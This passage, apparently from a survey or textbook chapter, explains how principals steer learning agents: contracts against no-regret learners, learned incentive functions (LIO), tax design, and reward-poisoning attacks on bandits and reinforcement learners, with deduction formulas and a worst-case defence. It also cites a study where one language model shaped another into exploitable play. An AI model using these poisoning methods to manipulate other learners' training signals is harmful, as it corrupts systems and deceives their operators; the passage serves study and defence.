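where $U^*$ is the Stackelberg value. The margin $G$ measures how clearly the principal can single out an action. For every action, some contract makes it better than all the others by at least $G$. In the three-action example, some effort is the hardest action to single out, and a share of 1/2 makes it better than the other two by 1/12. With payments of at most 1, a swap regret of 0.001 per round therefore lets the principal exceed 1/3 by no more than 0.012.

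A learner does not always benefit from this protection. In the four-action example, a principal that knew it faced a no-swap-regret learner would offer the 10% contract, and the learner would earn nothing instead of 0.5 per round. Guruganesh and colleagues make the same point about their own family of games, where the learner earns less by using the algorithm with the stronger guarantee.

The protection can also fail when the learner has private information, for example when the learner is a buyer who knows what an item is worth to them. Lin and Chen cite auctions and other games in which a principal does much better than $U^*$ against such a learner, even one with no swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) identifies a stricter condition, low linear swap regret, that a learner must meet to prevent the principal from getting more than the Stackelberg value in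 a wider class of games.

### When nobody knows how long the game will last

The principal's gain from a free-fall contract depends on when the game ends. If the principal plans for 1,200 rounds and the game ends after 600, the principal has earned 1/3 per round and gained nothing from the plan. If the game continues past round 1,200, the learner stops working unless the payments resume.

The principal could then offer slightly more than 1/3, which keeps the learner at some effort, and earn the usual 1/3 per round. It would stay 100 ahead of the best fixed contract, but that lead would shrink in relative terms, from 25% after 1,200 rounds to 2.5% after 12,000. To get further ahead this way again, the principal would first have to raise the average share back to 2/3. Even if it handed over the entire reward every round, this would take another 1,200 rounds, during which it would earn nothing.

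Guruganesh and colleagues proved that no principal can keep a given percentage advantage over the best fixed contract indefinitely. The limit depends on the ratio between the longest and shortest lengths the game might have. For the three-action example, their proof implies that the principal cannot have an advantage of $\varepsilon$ at every possible end date once this ratio exceeds $e^{1/(2\varepsilon)}$. For a 10% advantage, this bound is about 148, although the advantage may become impossible at a much smaller ratio.

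If a free-fall contract would beat the best fixed contract when the end date is known, the principal can still get some advantage when the end date is uncertain, as long as the uncertainty is finite. The principal can do this by choosing at random among contracts timed for different end dates, but the guaranteed gain shrinks quickly as the range of possible dates widens. The learner doesn't have this problem, because it can have no regret without knowing how long the game will last.

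### Beating the Stackelberg value in other games

A leader can also beat the Stackelberg value through its own moves, without paying anyone. In a version of an example by Deng and colleagues, the leader picks the row, and the first number in each cell is its payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the follower plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Middle and the leader gets −2. The most the leader can get by committing is 0.

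Against a mean-based learner, the leader plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner plays Left, and Middle builds up a large deficit. Once the leader switches, Left loses its small lead almost immediately. Middle is now the best action in each round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its deficit. The learner therefore plays Right, and the leader averages about 0.99 per round over the whole game. The learner avoids Middle because it still counts the losses from the first half. The contract also relies on the learner's memory, but uses it to keep the learner at an action that has become bad.

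Lin and Chen found a similar effect when the principal controls only information. In their example, a sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals to a learner. For the first half of the game, each signal reveals the state, and then the sender swaps the signals' meanings. The learner keeps separate totals for each signal, so the earlier rounds still affect its responses. The sender averages about 1/2 per round, while no fixed way of signalling would earn it more than 0.

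Such gains are impossible in zero-sum games, where Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. With two or more learners, a leader may not even reach that value, according to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a point in space, with one region for each action the learner might play. The leader's moves steer this point, and the best sequence of moves takes it along the most profitable path through the regions. The problem is easy for linear contracts because the regions lie along a single line from no payment to full payment, so the learner can't skip an action as the point moves down the line.

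Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, in general, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of moves whose average payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best possible. This holds for a broad range of mean-based learners, even when the leader knows the learner's exact rule and can randomise its moves. Contracts are only one kind of game, so the result doesn't settle how hard it is to find the best non-linear contract. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) lists other special cases that do have efficient methods: games in which each side has two actions and the learner uses multiplicative weights, and games against learners with a small memory.

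## An agent trained to reward other learning agents

The employer in the previous section had to know the worker's costs before it could time its payments. A principal can also be a program that learns which rewards to give by observing the effects of the rewards it has given. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces such a program, called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each LIO agent learns how to act in a game, like any reinforcement learner. It also learns an incentive function, a neural network that takes in what the other agents just did and sets a reward for each.

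### Why giving a reward is unlike other actions

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, a player who leaves through a door gets 10 points, but the door opens only if the other player pulls a lever, and the player who pulls it loses 1 point. A player who goes to the door while nobody pulls the lever also loses 1 point. Neither player gains by pulling the lever, so ordinary reinforcement learners either stay put or go to the closed door. A reward of slightly more than 1 point for pulling the lever would lead one player to pull it and let the other leave.

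Agents may not learn to reward each other if "give a reward" is simply added to each player's list of actions, because a reinforcement learner usually judges an action by what follows in the same episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, often over many episodes. In the episode where it gives the reward, the giver loses some of its own reward and gains nothing in return.

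### Differentiating through the recipient's update

LIO instead calculates how the reward changes what the recipient learns. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the recipient's policy and $\eta$ those of the giver's incentive function. After an episode, the recipient updates to

$$\hat\theta=\theta+\beta\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\,G_t(\eta),$$

where $\beta$ is its step size, $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability it gave to the action it took at time $t$, and $G_t$ is the total reward it received from then on, incentives included. The update makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, so a larger incentive gives a stronger push.

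The recipient then plays a new episode with $\hat\theta$, and the giver's own return $J$ depends on how it plays. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\eta J=\Bigl(\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\eta}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta}J.$$

The first factor is how a different incentive would have changed the recipient's update. The second is how a change in the recipient would change the giver's return. The giver adjusts $\eta$ in the direction of this gradient, minus a penalty term for the rewards it gives. With several recipients, it sums one such product per recipient.

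The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the calculation with a recipient that has a single parameter. The first number in each cell is the giver's payoff:

| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
|---|---|---|
| Giver cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Giver defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating costs the recipient 1 whatever the giver does, and it is always worth 2 to the giver. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the recipient cooperates and $\eta$ the reward it gets for doing so. Using expected rewards, the recipient's update is $\hat\theta=\theta+\beta(\eta-1)$. If $\beta=0.1$, raising $\eta$ by 1 raises $\hat\theta$ by 0.1, which is worth $0.1\times2=0.2$ to the giver. Leaving out the cost of rewards for now, a giver with a step size of 1 therefore raises $\eta$ by 0.2 after each update:

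| Updates so far | Reward for cooperating | Chance that the recipient cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 100% |

Cooperation falls at first because the reward is still too small to make up for what the recipient loses by cooperating. The giver raises the reward anyway, since the gradient shows that the recipient would have moved less towards defection if the reward had been higher. An agent that judged rewards only by their results would have seen cooperation fall as it gave more.

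Yang and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to prove that two LIO agents, each rewarding the other, converge to mutual cooperation in this game. The proof assumes exact gradients and leaves out the penalty an agent incurs for giving rewards.

### Who bears the cost

That omission matters, because by the end of the table the giver is giving away 3 for cooperation that is worth only 2 to it. If the giver counted everything it gives away, then when the recipient cooperates half the time, raising $\eta$ by 1 would lose it 0.5 per game and gain it 0.2, so it would never start giving rewards while cooperation stayed at that level. Yet a lasting reward of just over 1 would leave the giver better off. The gradient misses this because it credits a reward with the effect of only one update, although the effects of many updates add up.

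LIO avoids this by multiplying the cost by a weight. With a weight of 0.1 in the example, the reward rises until the recipient always cooperates. Raising it further has no benefit, so the cost term brings it back down towards 1. Yang and colleagues report that results were sensitive to this weight. Too large a value drove all rewards to zero before they could have any effect, and a value of zero could lead to wasteful payments. They used zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in their largest game, so the givers in those games learned as if rewards were free or nearly free.

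### What the 2020 experiments found

In Escape Room, groups of LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. (The three-player game needs two players at the levers, so the best total is 10 − 2.) Policy-gradient learners without incentives got negative totals. Learners that treated giving rewards as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely across 20 runs.

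In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents reached a joint payoff near −2, the best available. When a LIO agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself, and their joint payoff was near −3.

The largest test was Cleanup, in which two agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. An agent that cleans leaves the apples to the other. One LIO agent came to specialise in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than ordinary learners, which cleaned and then competed for the apples, and nearly as many as a single program trained to control both agents. Late in training, the collector's incentive function also rewarded a scripted agent that fired its cleaning beam and missed. The collector's real partner had probably stopped missing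 by then, so the function no longer had examples of misses to learn from.

Recipients did not always benefit. In a version of Escape Room where only one player could use the door, the other player, an ordinary learner, averaged less than the 0 it would have earned by doing nothing. Early rewards had made it likely to pull the lever, and as it explored less, it kept pulling even when the reward no longer made up for the penalty for pulling. The worker under a free-fall contract also kept working at a loss, in that case because working still led in accumulated rewards.

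### Shaping a learner without paying it

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which one agent deliberately influences how another learns. Most such methods work through the agent's own moves. Like LIO, the earlier method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness differentiates through the other agent's update, but its agent can influence the other only by changing how it plays. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that a small language model can learn to shape another model by observing how that model's play changes from episode to episode. The shaping model led the other into exploitable play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and improved coordination in the stag hunt.

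### A central designer

A government or platform could use the same gradient to serve a whole group. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor had already built a planner for simple games that sets rewards and punishments by anticipating players' next updates. Cooperation lasted in some games after the planner was switched off, while in others it needed continuing rewards that shrank over time.

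In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to larger games. A meta-gradient is a gradient taken through another learning process, as in LIO. Their designer maximises the group's total reward minus the incentives it gives, and the players are ordinary learners that cannot reward each other. In Escape Room with five players and two levers, the designer reached the optimum of about 26, which is 30 for the three players who leave, minus 2 for the levers and about 2 in incentives. With ten players and five levers, it reached about 40.

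A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's settings. Nobody leaves the room until the incentive exceeds 1, so below that level the designer gets no sign that it is making progress.

The researchers also tested the designer on a simulated economy in which agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The designer sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents. It aims to maximize productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. Over four runs, it outperformed both an ordinary reinforcement-learning designer and the US federal tax schedule. The gap between the two learning designers was smaller than in Escape Room because agents earn something under any tax, which means both designers always get feedback.

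One run shows the risk of looking only one update ahead. After about 1,300 episodes, the designer had made incomes nearly equal by taxing skilled agents heavily, and its score peaked. The agents then learned that high earnings were not worth the effort, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the designer changed the taxes. Such a drop is tolerable in a simulation, but learning tax policy this way would be expensive in a real economy.

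### Contracts with a reinforcement learner

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such short-sightedness by having the agent optimise fully against the principal's contracts. At each step of a game, the principal offers a contract with payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent chooses an action. The method alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts for that policy.

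They prove that in a game with $T$ steps, at most $T+1$ rounds of this lead to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is optimal from every point in the game onwards. The last step has no future to consider, so the plans for it are right after the first round. The plans for the second-to-last step are right after the next round, and so on back to the start. The principal can't use a free-fall contract here, because the agent does not lag behind the payments.

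With several agents, the principal looks for payments that make its recommended action best for each agent whatever the others do, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents earn 1 for collecting a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for taking one of the other's. Selfish agents take both kinds. During training, the principal raised the agents' total earnings to the best possible level while paying out just over 30% of that total. New agents trained from scratch under the finished contracts followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations, and their total stayed close to the best. Spending the same budget as a fixed share of total earnings worked much less well, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

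The results of incentive design can depend heavily on how the players' response is calculated. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) differentiates through a neural network that predicts which equilibrium the players will reach. With contracts aimed at correlated equilibria, the principal gained an average of 0.25 according to the network but only 0.05 according to an exact solver. By the solver's figures, nearly half the contracts left the principal worse off than offering none. The designer may have learned to exploit the network's errors.

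Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that their method converges when one leader pays several independent followers, but only to a stationary point, where no small change in the payments helps. In their example, the leader gains 5 if one of two followers changes its destination and 6 if both do. The first follower requires a payment of 1 to change, and the second requires 2. The leader does best by paying only the first, which leaves it with 4, but paying only the second, both or neither is also a stationary point. In a larger test, the leader ended up with 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the starting policies.

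### What the giver has to know

In its basic form, LIO requires the recipient's policy parameters and update rule, which a rival company would be unlikely to share. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the recipient's policy from its actions and simulates the update. This version solved both Escape Room games, though more slowly. It still required the recipient's observations and rewards, and the knowledge that the recipient learned by policy gradient.

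An error about the learning rule could matter more than these tests suggest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, a giver that gets the recipient's step size wrong still adjusts the reward in the right direction if giving rewards doesn't reduce its own return. If it does, the same error can determine whether the giver offers any reward, because the estimated benefit is proportional to the step size the giver assumes.

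Ivanov and colleagues' principal needs access to the agent's estimates of future reward during training, but not afterwards. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal without such access tries 21 possible shares of the reward over 3,000 episodes and ends up close to the theoretical best. However, the agent there has finished learning. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers an agent whose beliefs about the effects of its actions differ from the principal's, so the principal has to infer those beliefs before it can design a good contract.

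LIO also assumes that recipients can't refuse a reward. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), by contrast, agents should reject any contract with a negative expected return. A recipient with that option could have turned down the lever job that left it with a negative return.

LIO is also sensitive to the size of the payoffs. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with LIO cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma at the original payoffs but did worse when the payoffs were rescaled, although the dilemma was the same. In the 2020 experiments, the reward one agent could give another in this game was capped at 3. If all payoffs were ten times as large, an agent would lose 10 by cooperating, and no permitted reward could make up for that.

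Altmann and colleagues instead have agents exchange the differences between their rewards. If one player defects and gets 0 while the other cooperates and averages −3, the exchange in effect swaps the two payoffs. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, at any scale. They prove that the exchange creates this incentive, but not that learners will converge to cooperation. The exchange also relies on honest reports, since a defector that reported −3 would escape the penalty.

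### When several agents can give rewards

If everyone benefits from cooperation, each agent would prefer that others do the work of sustaining it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that when agents learned to give each other incentives, cooperation kept rising and collapsing during training. They traced this to a second-order dilemma, in which agents cooperate but leave the rewarding and punishing to others.

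They show this collapse in a game where ten agents can contribute to a common fund, and contributors can also give up 0.35 to punish each defector. For each defector it expects, an agent that contributes and punishes is 0.35 worse off than one that only contributes. Learners therefore stop punishing, and defecting becomes the better choice again. The collapse is not inevitable, since Yang and colleagues got LIO to solve an Escape Room with five players. In that game, though, a player at the door gets 10 directly from the lever pullers' work, so it has a strong reason to reward them.

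Dong and colleagues stabilise cooperation by encouraging agents that act alike to reward and punish alike. In the ten-agent game, they do this by switching the less common type of contributor to the more common one with probability 0.2. If enough contributors already punish, the rest start punishing too and cooperation lasts. The researchers impose this switching rule, so the result does not show that self-interested agents would adopt it themselves.

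## Falsifying rewards to force a target behaviour

Punishing defectors takes a lot of resources while there are many of them and almost none once they stop defecting. A principal that can lower learners' rewards as well as raise them can use this difference to maintain behaviour the learners would otherwise give up.

Ma, Wu and Zhu study such a principal in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*. The principal is a game designer who knows the original game and wants the players to settle on one combination of actions. Before each round, the designer can replace the game's whole table of losses, where a loss is a reward with the sign reversed. The players are no-regret learners, and each sees only its own loss from the combination played. The designer incurs a penalty based on how much the new losses differ from the original ones for that combination only.

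### A game in which the target always wins

The simplest design leaves the losses at the target untouched and uses the same new table in every round. It needs some room: each player's loss at the target must be at least $\rho$ away from both the lowest and the highest loss the game allows. Suppose $d$ of the $M$ players play their target actions, and let $\ell_i^\dagger$ be player $i$'s original loss at the target. The player's new loss is

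$$\begin{cases}\ell_i^\dagger-\bigl(1-\tfrac{d}{M}\bigr)\rho & \text{if player } i \text{ plays its target action,}\\[4pt] \ell_i^\dagger+\tfrac{d}{M}\,\rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With two players, losses between 0 and 1, a target loss of 0.5 and $\rho=0.5$, each player faces these losses:

| | Other player on target | Other player off target |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Off target | 0.75 | 0.5 |

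The target action saves 0.25 whatever the other player does. With $M$ players, switching to the target action raises $d$ by one, so the formula gives a saving of $(1-1/M)\rho$ in every case.

Each miss therefore adds exactly $(1-1/M)\rho$ to a player's regret. If no player's regret exceeds $R$, the number of rounds in which anyone misses is at most

$$\frac{M^2}{(M-1)\rho}\,R.$$

When regret grows as $T^a$, this is of order $M\,T^a$. In the example, regret of $\sqrt T$ allows each player $4\sqrt T$ misses, so at least one player misses the target in at most 8,000 of a million rounds, or 0.8%. The designer changes each player's loss by at most 0.75 in those rounds and leaves it unchanged in the others, so the changes to both players' losses total at most 12,000, or 0.012 per round.

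With the same regret, the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for steering by payments allows players to miss the target in up to 9% of a million rounds. The payer has to pay for the margin that keeps players on target, so it chooses a small one. This designer gets a margin of 0.25 without paying for it. Its share of missed rounds and its average cost shrink as $T^{-1/2}$, compared with $T^{-1/4}$ for payments.

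### Targets at the edge of the allowed range

The design fails if the target behaviour already gives a player the worst possible loss, because no alternative can be made to look worse. Suppose the designer wants one player in rock-paper-scissors to play Rock and the other to play Paper. The first player loses every round, for a loss of 1, which is the highest the game allows.

The designer can instead begin with a false loss at the target and slowly return it to the truth. To do this, the designer takes a weighted average of two loss tables. The first is the design above with a moderate loss at the target, such as 0, and the second assigns the target's true losses to every outcome. In round $t$ the first table gets a weight of $t^{a+\varepsilon-1}$, which shrinks over time. With $a=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the player who chooses Rock against Paper has a loss of 0 in round 1, 0.75 in round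 1,000 and 0.96 in round ten million, which is close to the most the game allows. Any other choice would still be worse, by 0.5, 0.13 and 0.02 in those rounds.

The margin must not shrink too quickly. Over $T$ rounds the margins add up to order $T^{a+\varepsilon}$, which outgrows the players' regret of $T^a$, so misses are limited to order $M\,T^{1-\varepsilon}$. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces misses further but keeps the false loss at the target in place for longer, at a cost of order $T^{a+\varepsilon}$. The best compromise is $\varepsilon=(1-a)/2$. If regret grows as $\sqrt T$, misses and cost then both grow as $T^{3/4}$, so their averages per round shrink as $T^{-1/4}$. Payments give the same rate, because here too the designer incurs a cost for its margin in every round.

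### What the simulations found

Ma, Wu and Zhu tested the designs on four games. Each pair of figures below compares runs of 10,000 rounds with runs of 10 million.

| Game | Target | Rounds on target | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | All three players volunteer | 60%, 98% | 0.98, 0.05 |
| Shared pasture | Two farmers graze 10 sheep each | 41%, 98% | 9.4, 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both stay silent | 85%, 99% | 0.71, 0.03 |
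| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock against Paper | 34%, 88% | 1.7, 0.40 |

The costs are higher in the pasture game because the farmers' losses range from −58 to 0. Rock-paper-scissors required the slower design for targets at the edge. A reported loss of 0.75 might also make a player suspicious, since a round can only be a win, a tie or a defeat. Another version of the design therefore reports only wins and defeats, mixed at random to give the right average. A loss of 0.75, for example, is reported as a defeat seven times in eight. This version also kept the players on target in 88% of ten million rounds.

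The low costs depend on how the designer counts them. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that player loses 1 and the other loses 5. The designer raises the lone confessor's loss to 2.5 and lowers the other player's to 1.5. These changes total 5 for each of the two outcomes in which one player confesses alone, or 10 for the whole table. Ma, Wu and Zhu mention that a designer might have to pay for every change it proposes. It would then pay 10 in every round, instead of 0.03.

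### Why the target need not be an equilibrium

Nonnegative payments that vanish on average cannot sustain mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is not an equilibrium. If they did, each player would lose about 2 per round. If a player had always confessed while its partner stayed silent, it would have lost about 1, or less with payments. Its regret would therefore be at least about 1 per round, which contradicts the assumption that it has no regret. The same argument rules out any target from which some player gains by deviating alone.

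A payer can make silence more attractive, but must then pay each player at least 1 per round for as long as the silence lasts. The designer instead makes confessing alone less attractive, and pays for that only when someone confesses.

This difference also changes what the principal can earn. In the first worked example, B is worth 0.1 less to the learner than A. A principal that gains 1 from each play of B keeps 0.9 per round under the best payment scheme of Zhang and colleagues. If the principal could instead deduct 0.2 from the reward for A, B would become the better action by 0.1. The learner would then rarely play A, so the principal would pay for few deductions and its average earnings would approach 1 per round.

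| What the principal can do | Targets it can sustain | Cost per round in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Make nonnegative payments | Equilibria in which nobody randomises | Goes to zero |
| Make payments and privately recommend actions | Also correlated equilibria and equilibria with randomising | Goes to zero |
| Keep paying forever | Any combination of actions | What the players could gain by deviating alone |
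| Raise and lower losses | Any combination of actions | Goes to zero |

The last row includes only the designer's cost, not the losses of the players. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the player made to play Rock keeps losing. The designer must also be able to impose fines or tamper with the signal the players learn from, which a designer who only pays players doesn't need to do.

### Attacks on a single learner

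The design formula gives no margin when there is only one player, but a single learner is simpler to mislead. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picked. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between such an algorithm and its rewards. Whenever the algorithm picks an option other than the attacker's target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that option's observed average below the target's, with a safety margin for chance. The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged and does not need to know the true averages.

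One of the attacked algorithms picks the option with the best average reward so far, except that in round $t$ it picks at random with probability $1/t$. Over 10,000 rounds it picks at random about ten times, and with two options, about half of those picks are the one the attacker doesn't want. The attacker has to falsify the reward only on those picks, so the total change it makes to the rewards grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm picked the worse option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. A more cautious algorithm, which favours options it has rarely tried, picked the worse option under attack in all but 2 of ten million rounds.

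The attacker could also promote the target by inflating its rewards, but then a successful attack would cost something in nearly every round.

### Longer tasks

In tasks with several states, an action also affects which state the learner reaches next. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that can change the rewards, the transitions between states, or both. The attacker wants its target policy to outperform every other policy by a margin $m$. With ten states and two actions there are 1,023 other policies, but the attacker only needs to ensure that the target outperforms the ten that differ from it in a single state.

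If the learner plans once from a table of rewards, the attacker can alter any entry. If the learner keeps learning from experience, the attacker should leave the target's own actions alone, since any change to them would cost something at every visit. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, state the smallest deduction that then works for another action:

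$$\Bigl[\,\text{advantage}+\frac{m}{\mu}\,\Bigr]^+.$$

The advantage is what the learner would gain by taking the action once and then following the target policy. $\mu$ is the share of time the learner would spend in that state if it always took the action there, and the plus sign means the deduction is never negative. For an advantage of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the attacker deducts 1.2 if $\mu$ is 0.5 and 3 if $\mu$ is 0.05. An action taken in a rarely visited state has little effect on the overall score, so the attacker has to deduct much more to create the same margin.

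In some settings, changing transitions suits an attacker better than falsifying rewards. In a warehouse, for example, it may be easier to influence demand, which determines future stock, than to falsify the profits. But changing transitions cannot always force the target behaviour. If an action's immediate reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, and the best and worst next states differ in value by only 0.5, the learner will still prefer that action even if it leads to the worst state.

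The attacker in the 2021 paper starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning rule. It faces a series of learners and gives the early ones rewards decided by coin flips. These learners try every action because none proves better than another, and the attacker uses their experience to estimate the environment. It then chooses reward deductions that would force the target behaviour in every environment consistent with the data. This attacker is not much less efficient than one that knows the environment from the start.

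### Adapting to what the learner currently believes

These deductions are fixed in advance for each state and action. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared them with attacks that also depend on the learner's current estimates. The study limited how much the attacker could change any one reward and counted the rounds before the learner consistently followed the target policy, regardless of the total change in rewards.

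Fixed deductions can be very slow because the learner has to reach, by chance, every state where the attacker wants to change its behaviour, which can take time exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker rewards steps towards one of these target states, changes the learner's preference there, and moves on to the next. If there are few target states and the attacker can make large enough changes to the rewards, the time grows only polynomially.

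The main example is a row of five cells with a prize at the right-hand end, where the attacker wants the learner to walk left into a wall. An attacker who can change each reward by less than 0.0069 cannot keep the learner going left, because the accumulated changes are too small to outweigh the advantage of going right. With a limit of 0.2, a fixed attack left the learner off target in about 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 left it off target in about 30. The higher limit accounts for part of this difference, and at a limit of 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. With a limit of 2 for both, however, the number of rounds off target grew exponentially with the length of the row for fixed attacks and only linearly for adaptive ones.

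### Problems that resist cheap attacks

Most of this work looked for attacks that succeed. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues give a test for whether an attack can succeed with little falsification. They call a problem attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target behaviour in nearly all episodes, while the total falsification of rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test applies to linear decision problems, in which the learner describes each state and action by a list of features, and rewards and transitions depend linearly on these features.

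The test searches for false reward weights that put the target action ahead of every alternative by the largest possible gap, in every state the target policy visits. The weights must leave the rewards of the target policy's own actions unchanged and stay within a size limit. Standard software can solve this convex optimisation problem. The learning problem is attackable exactly when the largest gap is positive.

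When a learner assumes that rewards are linear, a false reward for one action can contradict what it has learned about another. Suppose a farmer's program assumes that the benefit of fertiliser is proportional to the amount, and one bag brings 0.3 while two bring 0.6. An attacker wants the program to use one bag. If the attacker leaves the result for one bag unchanged, the program's model implies 0.6 for two, so the largest gap in favour of one bag is −0.3. The attacker can report a poor harvest whenever the program tries two bags, but the many honest results from one bag keep raising the estimate for two. To succeed, the attacker would have to change the rewards by a total amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A program that treated one bag and two bags as unrelated options would be easy to mislead.

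If the gap is positive, the attacker can use the false weights whenever the learner strays, and a no-regret learner soon strays only rarely. If the gap is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that at least one standard learning algorithm, not designed to resist manipulation, withstands every attack that changes the rewards only a little in total. If the gap is exactly zero, their argument applies only to the kind of reward change that the test covers. For linear bandits, the single-step case, the test gives the same condition as earlier work.

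The researchers then tried the test on three simulated control tasks. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a linear model of each one. In one task, the attacker wanted a two-legged robot to run backwards. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the measure of success. When the test predicted failure, 88% to 95% of attacks failed. Separate training runs on the same task could produce one model that was attackable and another that was not. The prediction therefore applies to the learner's representation of the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that it may not apply to the task itself.

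### Planning for the worst true rewards

A learner that suspects an attack can exploit the attacker's effort to change the rewards as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that plans from a table of rewards that someone may have altered. They assume that the attacker made the smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes, that puts the target behaviour ahead of the alternatives by a certain margin. Such an attacker lowers an alternative no further than necessary, so the alternatives it had to lower end up exactly one margin behind the target, where the agent can look for them.

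Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, and the attacker wants B to look better by 0.1. The smallest change that does this is to report 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. The agent sees that A is exactly 0.1 behind and concludes that the true values are $0.45+x$ for A and $0.55-x$ for B, for some $x$ of zero or more. Always playing B could then be arbitrarily bad, while always playing A guarantees only 0.45. Tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 whatever $x$ is, so it is the best defence. If the agent had trusted the report, it would have played B and earned 0.

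The agent chooses the policy whose score is highest under the worst true rewards that could have led to the report. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true score is at least its score under the reported rewards, a minimum the agent can calculate. But in tasks where actions strongly affect which states come next, the policy can do worse than the attacker's target under some true rewards.

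Being suspicious can also lower the agent's reward when nobody has attacked. If the true values are 0.45 and 0.55, tossing a coin earns the agent 0.05 less per round on average than playing B. The agent has to decide how large a margin to distrust. If it distrusts only margins smaller than 0.1, it plays B in the example and has no protection. An attacker that expects this defence can choose a larger margin. To put B ahead by 0.5, it would have to change each reward by 0.75 instead of 0.55.

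In a simulated navigation task, the best policy scored 0.45 and the attacker's target policy scored −0.26. The defence scored clearly higher than the target policy as long as the agent allowed for a large enough margin. Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence, because alternative policies no longer scored exactly one margin below the target under the falsified rewards.

The defence works against an attacker that inflates the target's reward, because the agent then has reason to suspect that the target is worse than it looks. But when the agent learns from experience, the attacks that change rewards least only lower the rewards for the alternatives. In the example, such an attacker would report the true reward of 0 for B and −0.1 for A. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would still earn 0.5 on average, but an agent that knew the attacker's method would no longer do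 so. In the worst case, the reported reward for A would be true, and an agent planning for that case would play B.

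## A competitor that distorts its rival's estimate of profit

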